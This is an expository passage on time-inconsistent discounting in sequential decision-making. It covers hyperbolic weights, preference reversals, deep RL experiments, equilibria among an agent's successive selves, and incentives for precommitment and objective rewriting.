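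An agent can do well even when the bound is large. In the waiting example, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and a window of two steps leaves at step 3, one step later than it first planned. Step 3 is the best step under the full weights. But the truncated weights of step 1 ignore step 3, so under them the agent loses the entire value it planned to get, 0.54.

Without discounting, each reward that enters the window has a weight of 1, so the bound equals the length of the window, which is also the largest total reward possible in the window. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for an agent with a pure receding horizon, however far ahead it looks.

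## Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

With a receding horizon, an agent changes its plans because rewards it had ignored suddenly get full weight. Hyperbolic discounting can have a similar effect without any cut-off. The agent at step $k$ gives the reward of step $t$ the weight

$$d(k,t)=\frac{1}{1+\kappa\,(t-k)},$$

where the constant $\kappa>0$ determines how steeply the weights fall. With $\kappa=1$ they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but moving a reward from nine steps away to ten lowers its weight by only one eleventh.

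Suppose each step is a day, $\kappa$ is 1 per day, and the agent can have either 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days. The smaller sum is worth $100/31\approx3.23$ and the larger $110/32\approx3.44$, so the agent plans to wait for the larger. Thirty days later, it can have 100 dollars immediately or 110 dollars the next day. These are now worth 100 and 55, so it takes the 100. Its preference changes nine days before the smaller payment, when both sums are worth 10. A geometric agent compares 100 with $110\gamma$ every day, so its preference never changes.

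Psychologists use hyperbolic weights to describe how people, pigeons, rats and monkeys discount delayed rewards. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), George Ainslie found in the early 1980s that many people prefer 50 dollars now to 100 dollars in six months, but don't prefer 50 dollars in three months to 100 dollars in nine. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a study that asked people how much they would want later in place of 15 dollars today. The median answers were 30 dollars after three months, 60 after one year and 100 after three years, which imply yearly discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. Under geometric discounting, the three rates would be the same. A hyperbola fits better, but not exactly, because the answers imply different values of $\kappa$, about 4, 3 and 1.9 per year.

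The weights add up to an infinite total unless one raises them to a power above 1:

$$d(k,t)=\frac{1}{(1+\kappa\,(t-k))^{\beta}},\qquad \beta>1 .$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) proves the corresponding result for continuous time. If rewards are bounded, an exponent above 1 keeps the value finite. With an exponent of 1 or less, the value is infinite if rewards stay above some positive level. An exponent above 1 doesn't prevent reversals. With $\beta=2$, the agent still prefers the 110 dollars when the choice is a month away (discounted values of 0.107 and 0.104) and the 100 dollars on the day (100 and 27.5).

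### Temptation and procrastination

In the waiting example, hyperbolic discounting does little harm. An agent with $\kappa=0.0105$ plans at step 1 to leave at step 10. At step 9, leaving at once is worth 0.9000 and waiting until step 10 is worth 0.8996, so the agent leaves one step early, whereas the agent with a receding horizon waits forever.

If the cost comes before the benefit, the same weights lead to procrastination. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, take an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they would rather postpone it. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=0.02$ per day reproduce this reversal. On February 1, the discounted cost is 3.21 hours for April 1 and 3.25 hours for April 15, so the earlier date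 looks better. By April 1, these costs have risen to 7 and 6.25 hours, so the later date looks better.

### A simulated agent with three kinds of discount

Lamont and colleagues looked for preference reversals in a simulated agent that can take a reward of 4 at each step or follow a chain that gives 1,000 on every sixth move. Because the agent knows its environment, only its discount function and its search can make it change its plans.

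The search covered 10 steps with 10,000 samples per decision for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 steps with 100,000 samples per decision for power discounting. Lamont and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2, with $\beta=1$. They tested only one power discount, $\gamma_t=t^{-1.01}$. They reported the following results for runs of 200 steps.

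| Discount | Reported behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma\le0.4$ | always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.5$ | switches erratically | – |
| Geometric, $\gamma\ge0.6$ | stays on the chain | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa<1.8$ | always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | always plans to start along the chain at the next step | 792 |
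| Hyperbolic, $\kappa>1.8$ | stays on the chain | 33,000 |
| Power, exponent 1.01 | small reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then the chain | 15,412 |

At $\kappa=1.8$, the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then make the six moves to the large one. It made the same plan at every step, so it never set off for the large reward, and all 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent. No actions counted as inconsistent at any other setting. Hyperbolic weights make an agent change its plan only when the options are close enough in value for the shift in weights to reverse their order.

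The setting at which the agent procrastinated is harder to explain. A larger $\kappa$ means steeper discounting, so it should make the agent less patient, but Lamont and colleagues report the opposite. Under their printed formula with $\kappa=1.8$, starting along the chain at once is worth about 101 and waiting one step first is worth about 90, so an exact planner would start at once. It would procrastinate only for $\kappa$ above about 8. At $\kappa=10$, starting at once is worth 19.8 and waiting one step is worth 20.5, so the best plan is to wait one step and then start, as the simulated agent kept planning to do.

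The other two discounts also gave results that differ from exact planning. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent was erratic at $\gamma=0.5$ because the two policies have similar values and the search is slightly inaccurate. But the first large reward alone is worth about 31, while always taking the small reward is worth about 8. With the power discount, the large reward is worth about 164 at the first step and the small rewards about 10, so the discount weights can't explain why the agent ignored the chain for 100 steps.

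Sampling could explain some of this. The agent finds the large reward only if a simulated future contains the right six moves in a row. The search was set to explore very little, so it may have settled on the certain reward of 4 too early. Lamont and colleagues note that reproducing the hyperbolic results with later versions of their software may require different search settings. The reversed effect of $\kappa$ suggests that the code may also have differed from the printed formula. The experiment is a clear example of endless procrastination, but it is poor evidence about which values of $\kappa$ cause it.

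### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A constant, known risk of termination has the same effect as geometric discounting. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou derived what follows if the risk is constant but unknown. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) restates his derivation.

Let $\lambda$ be the hazard rate, so that the agent survives $n$ steps with probability $e^{-\lambda n}$. The agent doesn't know $\lambda$. It starts with an exponential prior, which has density $\tfrac1\kappa e^{-\lambda/\kappa}$ and mean $\kappa$. Averaged over this prior, its chance of surviving $n$ steps is

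$$\int_0^\infty \frac1\kappa\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+\kappa n}.$$

Each possible hazard rate gives an exponential curve, but the average of these curves is a hyperbola. High hazard rates account for most of the early deaths. If the agent is still alive after a long time, its hazard rate is probably low, so one more step adds little danger.

Other priors over the hazard rate give different discount curves. If every hazard rate between 0 and $\kappa$ is equally likely, the chance of survival is $(1-e^{-\kappa n})/(\kappa n)$. A gamma prior, which generalises the exponential one, gives the variant with the exponent $\beta$. The sum of the survival probabilities is the number of rewards the agent can expect to live to collect. Under the exponential prior this sum is infinite, because the prior puts enough weight on hazard rates near zero.

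Now suppose the agent has survived to step $k$. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its prior by the chance of surviving this long, $e^{-\lambda k}$. The result is another exponential distribution, with the lower mean $\kappa/(1+\kappa k)$. Its weight for the reward of step $t$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa k}(t-k)}=\frac{1+\kappa k}{1+\kappa t}.$$

The numerator depends only on the step at which the agent decides, so it rescales all the remaining weights by the same factor. By the characterisation theorem, this agent is time consistent. In the example with two payments and $\kappa=1$, it waits for the larger sum.

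| | 100 dollars on day 30 | 110 dollars on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, deciding on day 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| Agent that keeps $\kappa=1$, deciding on day 30 | 100 | 55 |
| Agent that updates, deciding on day 30 | 100 | 106.6 |

The two agents have the same weights on day 0, so a hyperbolic curve alone doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) applies this to people. In every experiment Halevy knew of, subjects answered questions at a single point in time, so none of the experiments could show that people change their minds.

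Halevy also proved a more general result about people who discount for delay itself as well as for the risk of not receiving a reward. If they update their estimate of that risk by Bayes' rule, they are time consistent exactly when their discounting for delay is geometric, whatever the pattern of risk. The risk could be a broken promise rather than death. If some promises are always kept and others never are, a person who doesn't know which kind they have been given will discount the promised reward for this risk. Once the promise turns out to be reliable, they no longer need to.

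The risk of dying rises with age after about 14, which alone would make people more impatient about distant delays. Halevy shows that people can still be less impatient about distant delays if they don't know how frail they are. Someone who survives learns that they are probably robust, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's model can't explain the tax example. They argue that it even predicts the opposite, because a person who reaches the end of March has a lower estimate of the risk and should be more determined not to postpone. The weights don't support this second claim. In the example with two payments, the updating agent values the larger sum at 1.066 times the smaller one on both day 0 and day 30. The ratio stays the same although the agent's estimate of the present risk has fallen, because on day 0 it had already allowed for what it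 would know if it survived.

Their own explanation is that rewards may arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can wait for raspberries, which should ripen soon, or for more nourishing blackberries, which should ripen later. At first the blackberries are the better choice, partly because they may ripen early. As time passes and they don't ripen, an early harvest becomes less likely, and the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries. It switches because of what it has observed, and its original policy could already have included the switch. A reversal therefore doesn't prove inconsistency either, unless one knows what the agent has learned.

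### Hyperbolic values in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to estimate the value of actions from experience. Most methods rely on the Bellman recursion, which doesn't work for hyperbolic weights that restart at every step. Fedus and colleagues avoided this problem by building hyperbolic weights out of geometric ones:

$$\int_0^1\gamma^{\kappa n}\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{1+\kappa n}.$$

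The hyperbolic value of a fixed policy is therefore an average of its geometric values. Their program used the usual methods to learn values for a limited number of discount factors, then combined these values in a weighted sum.

They first tested this in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path $i$ has length $i^2$ and ends in a reward of $i$. In each run, the environment draws an unknown hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. With the matching $\kappa$, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates with a single $\gamma$ had errors of 0.566 or more. The advantage was much smaller under a uniform prior over hazard rates, where the errors were 0.235 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.266 for the best single $\gamma$. Because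 the agent chooses only once, Pathworld can't test whether it keeps to a plan.

Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, an established program for playing Atari video games. The hyperbolic version did better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they trained another version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using only one geometrically discounted value, and it did about equally well. The improvement seems to come from learning about several time scales at once, which helps the network represent the game, rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

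Schultheis and colleagues object that this agent's policy doesn't depend on time. If the weights represent survival, an agent that has survived to time $t$ should divide the chance of surviving to a later time by the chance of surviving to $t$, so its best action may change over time. In one of their simulations, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first because it may not live to benefit from the interest, then invests once its estimate of the risk has fallen.

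Schultheis and colleagues call this switch a preference reversal, but it differs from the reversal between 100 and 110 dollars. The investor becomes more patient with age and could have planned this from the start, whereas the agent that takes the 100 dollars breaks its plan because it becomes less patient as a reward approaches.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* makes a similar objection to the method of Fedus and colleagues, and corrects it for Atari games. Suppose the program combines discount factors $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_m$ with initial weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$. At step $t$ of a game, counting from 0, the corrected program gives the values learned with $\gamma_i$ the weight

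$$\frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t}}{w_1\gamma_1^{\,t}+\dots+w_m\gamma_m^{\,t}} .$$

The larger discount factors gain influence as the game goes on. If the program starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9, then after ten steps 0.9 has 99.7% of the weight. Sozou's agent would make the same calculation after surviving ten steps, with each $\gamma_i$ as a possible probability of surviving one step.

The corrected program did better than the version with unchanging weights in 39 of 50 games. The mean improvement was 39.89% and the median 18.14%, with three training runs per game. The corrected program kept a considerable advantage even when the inconsistent one also received information about the time. This is better evidence for the value of time consistency than the earlier comparison with Rainbow, because both programs here used hyperbolic discounting and learned about several time scales.

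The same paper examines how discounting interacts with risk aversion. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to one of six targets. From nearest to farthest, the targets offer rewards of 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30. Where a target has two possible rewards, they are equally likely. The table gives the best target for each combination of discount and attitude to risk.

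| Attitude to risk | Geometric, $\gamma=0.8$ | Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | second | first |
| Moderately averse | third | fifth |
| Strongly averse | fourth | sixth |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric weights at first, but more slowly after a delay of four steps. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the nearest gamble, while the risk-averse agents lose less by going on to a safer reward. The discount alone doesn't determine whether an agent will choose an early or a late reward.

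In a simulated savings problem, an agent can pay for one goal halfway through and another at the end. When the late goal is worth twice as much as the early one, the risk-neutral hyperbolic agent achieves the early goal more often than the geometric agent does. The hyperbolic agent is more impatient, but it keeps to its plan because it plans with the discount weights from the first step throughout. *Decoupling Time and Risk* nevertheless presents the result as a preference reversal.

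## Planning around one's own future choices

An agent that plans to wait for the 110 dollars but takes the 100 dollars when the day comes has mispredicted its own behaviour. Such an agent is naive, because it plans as if its later selves will share its present weights. A sophisticated agent knows how its weights will change, works out what it will do at each later step, and chooses its present action with those later choices in mind.

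Strotz drew this distinction in 1955. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits the two terms to the economist Robert Pollak. In Strotz's account, people who have learned to distrust their own plans can bind themselves in advance or look for the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning.

Robert Strotz's solution to the problem of consistent planning was wrong. He concluded that a consistent planner acts like a geometric discounter whose weights initially fall at the same rate as the true ones. For hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=1$, this gives $\gamma=e^{-1}\approx0.37$, so a reward ten steps away would have a weight of 0.00005 instead of 0.09. His derivation assumes that the planner's self at each moment only decides how to spread a fixed amount of consumption over a short interval. A real consumer can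 also consume more now and leave less for later, so they have to consider what their later selves would do with the rest. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that the analysis was defective. The theory that replaced it, which treats the selves as players in a game, was developed by Pollak, by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973), and by Steven Goldman (1980).

### The selves as players

Lattimore and Hutter extended this game to their general weights $d(k,t)$. There is one player for each step. Player $k$ chooses only the action at step $k$, and judges the resulting rewards by the weights of step $k$. A policy $\pi$ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own action while all the others keep to $\pi$. Write $V_k^{\pi}(h_{<k})$ for the value of $\pi$ after the history $h_{<k}$, by the weights of step $k$. The condition is

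$$V_k^{\pi}(h_{<k})\;\ge\;V_k^{\pi'}(h_{<k})$$

for every step $k$, every history $h_{<k}$, and every policy $\pi'$ that differs from $\pi$ only at step $k$.

The condition applies even to histories that $\pi$ never leads to, so an early self can't count on an action that a later self would have no reason to take.

If the game has a last step, backward induction finds an equilibrium. One first works out what the last self would do after every possible history, then what the self before it would do given that prediction, and so on back to the present.

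Lattimore and Hutter give a three-step example in which the agent can stop at step 1, stop at step 2, or continue to the end. At step 1, it weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the two remaining steps 3 and 1.

| Path | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Stop at step 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue to the end | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

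At step 1, stopping is worth 8 and going on to the end is worth 9. A naive agent continues because it expects to go on to the end, but at step 2 it prefers to stop, which is worth only 5 by its step 1 weights. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop at step 2, so it compares 8 with 5 and stops at step 1. It could get the 9 only by changing what its later self would do.

All the selves of a time-consistent agent rank policies in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter note that the naive policy and every equilibrium policy then have the same value as the optimal one.

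Foresight can also make no difference to what an inconsistent agent chooses. Pollak showed this for a consumer with logarithmic utility. Suppose the consumer has one unit to use up over three steps and always weighs the present and the next two steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At step 1, the best plan is to consume 0.55, then 0.27, then 0.18. At step 2, the consumer will instead take 0.30 and leave 0.15. A sophisticated consumer foresees this but still consumes 0.55 at step 1, because the fraction of the remainder that the next self takes, whatever it is, only adds a constant to the first self's utility, and that constant doesn't depend on how much the first self leaves.

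### Why an equilibrium exists

Backward induction starts from the last step, but an agent with an endless future has no last step. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium policy still exists under the same assumptions that guarantee an optimal policy. In particular, for the discount weights the agent uses at each step, the total discounted value of rewards after time t must approach zero uniformly across all policies as t grows.

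For each $n$, their proof changes the environment so that it gives no reward after step $n$. Backward induction then yields an equilibrium policy $\pi_n$ for this shortened game. As in their proof that an optimal policy exists, some subsequence of these policies converges to a policy $\pi$.

To see that $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the full game, suppose that some self could gain $\delta$ by changing its action. Some $\pi_n$ in the subsequence agrees with $\pi$ for so long that everything afterwards is worth much less than $\delta$ to this self. The same change would then be a gain in the shortened game, which is impossible because $\pi_n$ is an equilibrium there.

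The undiscounted waiting example violates the assumption about late rewards and has no equilibrium. If a self leaves in equilibrium, no later self can leave, because waiting for that later departure would give more reward. But if no later self leaves, the next self would get nothing by waiting and would prefer to leave. Never leaving is not an equilibrium either, because any self could gain by leaving.

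The existence result also depends on what information an equilibrium policy can use. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, report that consistent plans do not generally exist when plans can depend on past decisions only through their effect on the present state, such as the amount of capital left. This does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's result, because their policies can depend on the whole history and their agent chooses among finitely many actions.

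### Several equilibria in the waiting example

With a receding horizon of $H=2$, the naive agent in the waiting example never leaves. A sophisticated agent does leave, but the theory doesn't determine when.

The self at step $k$ counts only the rewards of steps $k$ and $k+1$. If it expects the next self to leave, it waits, because the reward for leaving at the next step, $(k+1)/(k+2)$, is more than the reward for leaving now, $k/(k+1)$. If it expects the next self to wait, it leaves, because waiting would bring no reward in either step. Leaving and waiting must therefore alternate, so there are exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent leaves at any odd step it reaches, so it leaves at step 1 and receives 1/2. In the other, it leaves at any even step it reaches, so it leaves at step 2 and receives 2/3.

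A longer window makes the problem worse. By the same reasoning, a window of $H$ steps means the departure steps are exactly $H$ apart, so there are $H$ equilibria. For $H=100$, their rewards range from 0.5 to 0.990.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, since it moves first, could choose between the two policies and would choose the even one. But if the self at step 2 could also choose, it would switch to the odd policy, because leaving at step 3 yields 3/4. The self at step 3 would switch back, and the agent would again never leave. The first self's choice helps only if the later selves treat it as settled, which the definition of equilibrium does not require. Lattimore and Hutter list the rational choice among equilibria as an open question.

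Economic models have the same difficulty. Benthall and Lujan describe work by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith on a standard growth model in which people give extra weight to the present. In this model, the game among a person's present and future selves has a continuum of equilibria. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) studied equilibria in continuous time in *Being serious about non-commitment*. Their analysis suggests that when the discount rate isn't constant, the theory no longer determines the level at which savings finally settle.

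### Equilibrium play is not discounting in disguise

Lattimore and Hutter show that consistent planning is not always equivalent to using a different discount function, contrary to what Strotz had thought. Their counterexample is an environment in which chance sends the agent left or right at step 1. On the left, the agent then faces the three-step example from above, with the example and its weights moved one step later. The right side is the same, except that stopping at the middle step gives a reward of 1 instead of 3.

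On the left, the agent takes the 4 at once, for the same reason as before. On the right, the later self prefers to continue, since stopping in the middle gives a reward of 1 and continuing gives 1 and then 3. The earlier self can therefore rely on it to continue, and turns down the 4 for a path worth 9.

Suppose an agent with a single, unchanging list of weights behaved this way, choosing the rewards 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 on the left and the reverse on the right. Lattimore and Hutter call this a contradiction, but an agent could make both choices if it were indifferent between the two sequences, as it is with the weights 1, 1 and 2/3. Raising the immediate reward on the right from 4 to 4.4 removes this exception. The equilibrium stays the same, since taking 4.4 is worth 8.8 and continuing is worth 9. The only weights that fit both choices are then zero at all three steps, which makes every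 policy equally good.

In some economic settings, a different discount does reproduce sophisticated behaviour. *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates* (2024) shows that an investor's equilibrium strategy is the one an investor with another discount rate would commit to at the start. That rate depends on a state variable as well as on the date, so, unlike a list of weights by date, it could differ between two branches like left and right. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines special cases in which the naive and sophisticated plans coincide and fit one unchanging utility function.

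### Computing an equilibrium

The existence proof does not show how to find an equilibrium. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for an agent that discounts geometrically at every step, but with a factor $g(t)$ that depends on the step $t$ at which it decides. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, where the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. There are finitely many states, and the agent knows the rules and always sees which state it is in.

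In one example, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. With a constant factor of 0.1, the best action in the starting state is to stay there, and with a constant factor of 0.8 it is to move to a second state. In equilibrium, the first self instead moves to a third state, receiving a reward of 4 for the move and 3 at every later step. It doesn't stay because the next self would then move to the second state, and the reward for that move is 0.

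The construction requires $g(t)$ to converge to a limit at which no two substantially different policies tie for best. Such ties can occur at only finitely many discount factors, so from some step $T$ onward, $g(t)$ is close enough to its limit that all selves have the same optimal policies. The construction assigns one of these policies to every self from $T$ onward, then uses backward induction for the earlier selves, evaluating each one's options by its own discount factor. The amount of computation grows with the square of $T$.

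Gan and colleagues consider a discount factor that stays constant up to step $T$ and is 0 afterwards, so all selves after $T$ are greedy. They prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which means every method needs exponential time in the worst case. With a constant discount factor, finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

The hardness result depends on measuring running time against the length of the problem's description. If $T$ is one billion, writing it down takes only 30 binary digits, but the construction has to work back through a billion steps. If the description has to be as long as $T$ itself, the hardness disappears.

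The difficulty comes from ordinary planning with a last step, not from conflict between the selves. In their proof, Gan and colleagues add a trap to every state, with a large reward followed by a larger penalty. Only the greedy selves fall into it, so the patient ones plan as if everything ended around step $T$. Computer scientists already knew that planning with a last step was this hard, and a time-consistent agent with a fixed lifetime faces the same problem.

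Approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$, exist whenever $g(t)$ has a limit, even at a tie. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, one can compute them by treating $g(t)$ as constant once it is close to its limit. Limiting how far ahead each self looks would not be enough on its own, because there would still be infinitely many selves, each depending on those just after it.

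### When naivety gets more done

A common, simple model of impatience gives full weight to the present and the same reduced weight to everything later. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a naive agent of this kind, which moves through a network of tasks towards a reward. A second agent, the principal, may add or remove links to make sure the naive agent completes certain tasks.

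In their example, an engineer counts the effort of the next task in full, and all later effort and the final reward at half. The reward is 36, which feels like 18, and he gives up if every route feels like more than 18 units of effort. His team lead wants him to do an evaluation. The direct route through it has three tasks of 10 units each, which feel like 20, so he would refuse. She removes a shortcut that skips the evaluation and adds a link to the evaluation from another route. The engineer starts on that other route, whose tasks take 10, 8 and 8 units and feel like 18. After the first task, finishing the route feels like 12, but following the new link, which takes 1 unit, and then doing the evaluation and the last task feels like 11. He switches and completes the evaluation.

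At the start, this path would have felt like an effort of 20.5. A sophisticated engineer with the same weights would have foreseen the switch and never begun, though the true effort of 31 is less than the reward. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes to the network is NP-hard even when the network is close to a tree, so an efficient general method is unlikely. The problem becomes manageable if the network is tree-like and the effort needed to finish can take only a few different values.

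Sophistication can even leave an agent worse off, as judged by the weights it had at the start. Suppose the agent must leave by step 4, and the reward for leaving is 0.25 at step 1, 0.40 at step 2, 0.65 at step 3 and 1 at step 4. At each step, the agent values any later reward at half its amount, however long the delay.

| Step | Leaving now | Waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
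|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The naive agent expects to hold out until step 4 but leaves at step 3 with 0.65. The sophisticated agent knows that it would leave at step 3, so it would leave at step 2 instead, and therefore it leaves at step 1 with 0.25. By the weights of step 1, the naive agent's result is worth 0.325, which is more than the sophisticated agent's 0.25. Tyson notes that O'Donoghue and Rabin, who study both procrastination and its opposite, call such premature action "preproperation".

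### Whether to play the equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to give an agent a time-consistent discount. They also hold that an agent that knows its weights will change would be irrational to plan as if they wouldn't, and that it is arguably rational for such an agent to play an equilibrium policy. The two views are compatible because the first is advice to a designer who can still choose the weights, and the second concerns an agent whose weights are already time-inconsistent.

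Sophistication is a doubtful assumption about people. Tyson complains that economists made it standard in applied work without properly comparing it with naivety, and he expects a realistic account of human behaviour to combine the two. An artificial agent can have its whole schedule of weights written into its definition, so it could know exactly how it will discount at every later step, as sophistication requires. It would still need a rule, accepted by all its selves, for choosing among equilibria. The case for equilibrium play is also weaker than the waiting example suggests. In that example, either equilibrium beats the naive result of 0, but the agent that had to leave by step 4 did worse because of its foresight. An equilibrium guarantees only that no single self can gain by departing from the policy alone.

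## Incentives to precommit and to self-modify

A sophisticated agent plans around its later selves because it can't control them. If it could remove some of their options or rewrite their objective, it would often do better by its present discount weights, and it would give something up to do so. Strotz saw this behaviour in people who join savings clubs despite the low interest. He gave up interest he could have used by choosing to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine.

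### The price of commitment

Let $V_k^*$ be the value of the best policy by the weights of step $k$. Let $V_k^{\text{free}}$ be the value, by the same weights, of what the agent will do if its later selves remain free to choose. The most it would pay for perfect control over them is

$$P_k = V_k^* - V_k^{\text{free}} .$$

This is exactly its regret from letting them choose. A time-consistent agent would pay nothing, because its later selves already do what it wants.

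The hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=1$ wants 110 dollars on day 31 but knows that it will take 100 dollars on day 30 instead. On day 0, securing the larger sum raises the discounted value from 3.23 to 3.44 dollars, so the agent would pay up to about 0.21 dollars that day to commit itself. It would also accept a binding contract that pays as little as 103.23 dollars on day 31.

| Day of decision | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of the 110 dollars | Gain from securing the 110 |
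|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 5.00 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 29 | 50.00 | 36.67 | −13.33 |
| 30 | 100.00 | 55.00 | −45.00 |

A lock that is worth 21 cents to the agent on day 0 therefore has to hold against a day-30 self that would pay up to 45 dollars to open it. If the agent can't remove an option, it can attach a penalty to it, which Strotz also counted as precommitment. The penalty for taking the 100 dollars has to exceed 45 dollars if it is due at once, and 90 dollars if it is due a day later, because the self on day 30 halves the value of anything a day away. An effective penalty costs the agent nothing, since the agent never has to pay it.

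If the later selves have several equilibria, the value of controlling one of them depends on which equilibrium they will play. In the waiting example with a window of two steps, control over the self at step 2 is worth 1/6 if the agent would otherwise leave at step 1, and nothing if it would leave at step 2 anyway.

Strotz thought that people would precommit far more often if they knew the future. Because they don't know it, they also pay to keep their options open. Suppose the debtor who owes the 110 dollars may go bankrupt, and the agent will know by day 30 whether this has happened. An agent locked into waiting gets nothing if the debtor is bankrupt, so it is better off without the lock if the chance of bankruptcy is above about 6%. Changing the later self's objective avoids this problem, because a self that wants the larger sum will still take the 100 dollars if the debtor is bankrupt.

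### The best successor

An agent that can rewrite its objective has to decide what its successor, the agent it becomes, should aim for. By its present weights, the best successor keeps those same weights and attaches them to calendar dates. If a hyperbolic agent rewrites itself at step $j$, the successor's weights are

$$d(k,t)=\frac{1}{1+\kappa\,(t-j)}\qquad\text{for every } k\ge j .$$

This successor achieves $V_j^*$ in every environment because it maximises the same objective as the agent at step $j$. By the characterisation theorem, a successor with weights in any other proportions would choose worse by that objective in some environment.

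Because these weights are tied to fixed dates, the successor is time consistent and has no reason to change its discount again. It also grows more patient. At step $k$ it discounts as if $\kappa$ were $\kappa/(1+\kappa\,(k-j))$, which is the same schedule as Sozou's agent, though the successor learns nothing about risk. With $\kappa=1$, this value is 1/31 after 30 days, so the successor waits for the 110 dollars.

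*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an equivalent formula for an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A reward $t$ periods ahead has weight $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the number of periods since the rewrite. *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (abramdemski, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, had already described the idea. It suggested that people may do something similar as they mature, though far from perfectly, and that their dislike of contradicting themselves helps them keep to earlier plans.

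The discount curve that the agent locks in by rewriting itself depends on the day it does so. If it waits until day 25, its weight for day 31 is 6/7 of its weight for day 30. The 110 dollars on day 31 are then worth only as much as 94.3 dollars on day 30, so the successor is committed to taking the 100 dollars on day 30.

The same rule turns an agent with a receding horizon of $H$ steps into one with a fixed lifetime. In the waiting example with $H=2$, the successor leaves at step 2 and gets 2/3, whereas the naive original never leaves. After those $H$ steps, the successor gives no weight to any further rewards. This doesn't affect the original agent's decision to self-modify, since it gives no weight to those later rewards either.

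### Why not exponential discounting?

A time-inconsistent agent that judges by its own present weights would generally not adopt exponential discounting, the best-known consistent kind, though people often assume it would. Strotz supposed that parents and social pressure teach people to discount exponentially.

Suppose the agent with $\kappa=1$ will face two choices. The first is between 75 dollars on day 1 and 100 dollars on day 2, and the second is between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31. By its weights on day 0, it wants the 75 dollars and then the 110. A geometric successor takes the 75 dollars only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.75, and waits for the 110 only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.91, so no value of $\gamma$ makes it do both.

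| Successor | Choices | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date hyperbola | 75, then 110 | 40.94 |
| None (the agent stays as it is) | 75, then 100 | 40.73 |
| Geometric, $\gamma<0.75$ | 75, then 100 | 40.73 |
| Geometric, $\gamma$ between 0.75 and 0.91 | 100, then 100 | 36.56 |
| Geometric, $\gamma>0.91$ | 100, then 110 | 36.77 |

In this environment, an agent that becomes a geometric discounter does no better than if it had stayed inconsistent, and may do worse. Geometric weights are the right choice only under an extra condition, such as a requirement that the successor's weights depend only on the delay.

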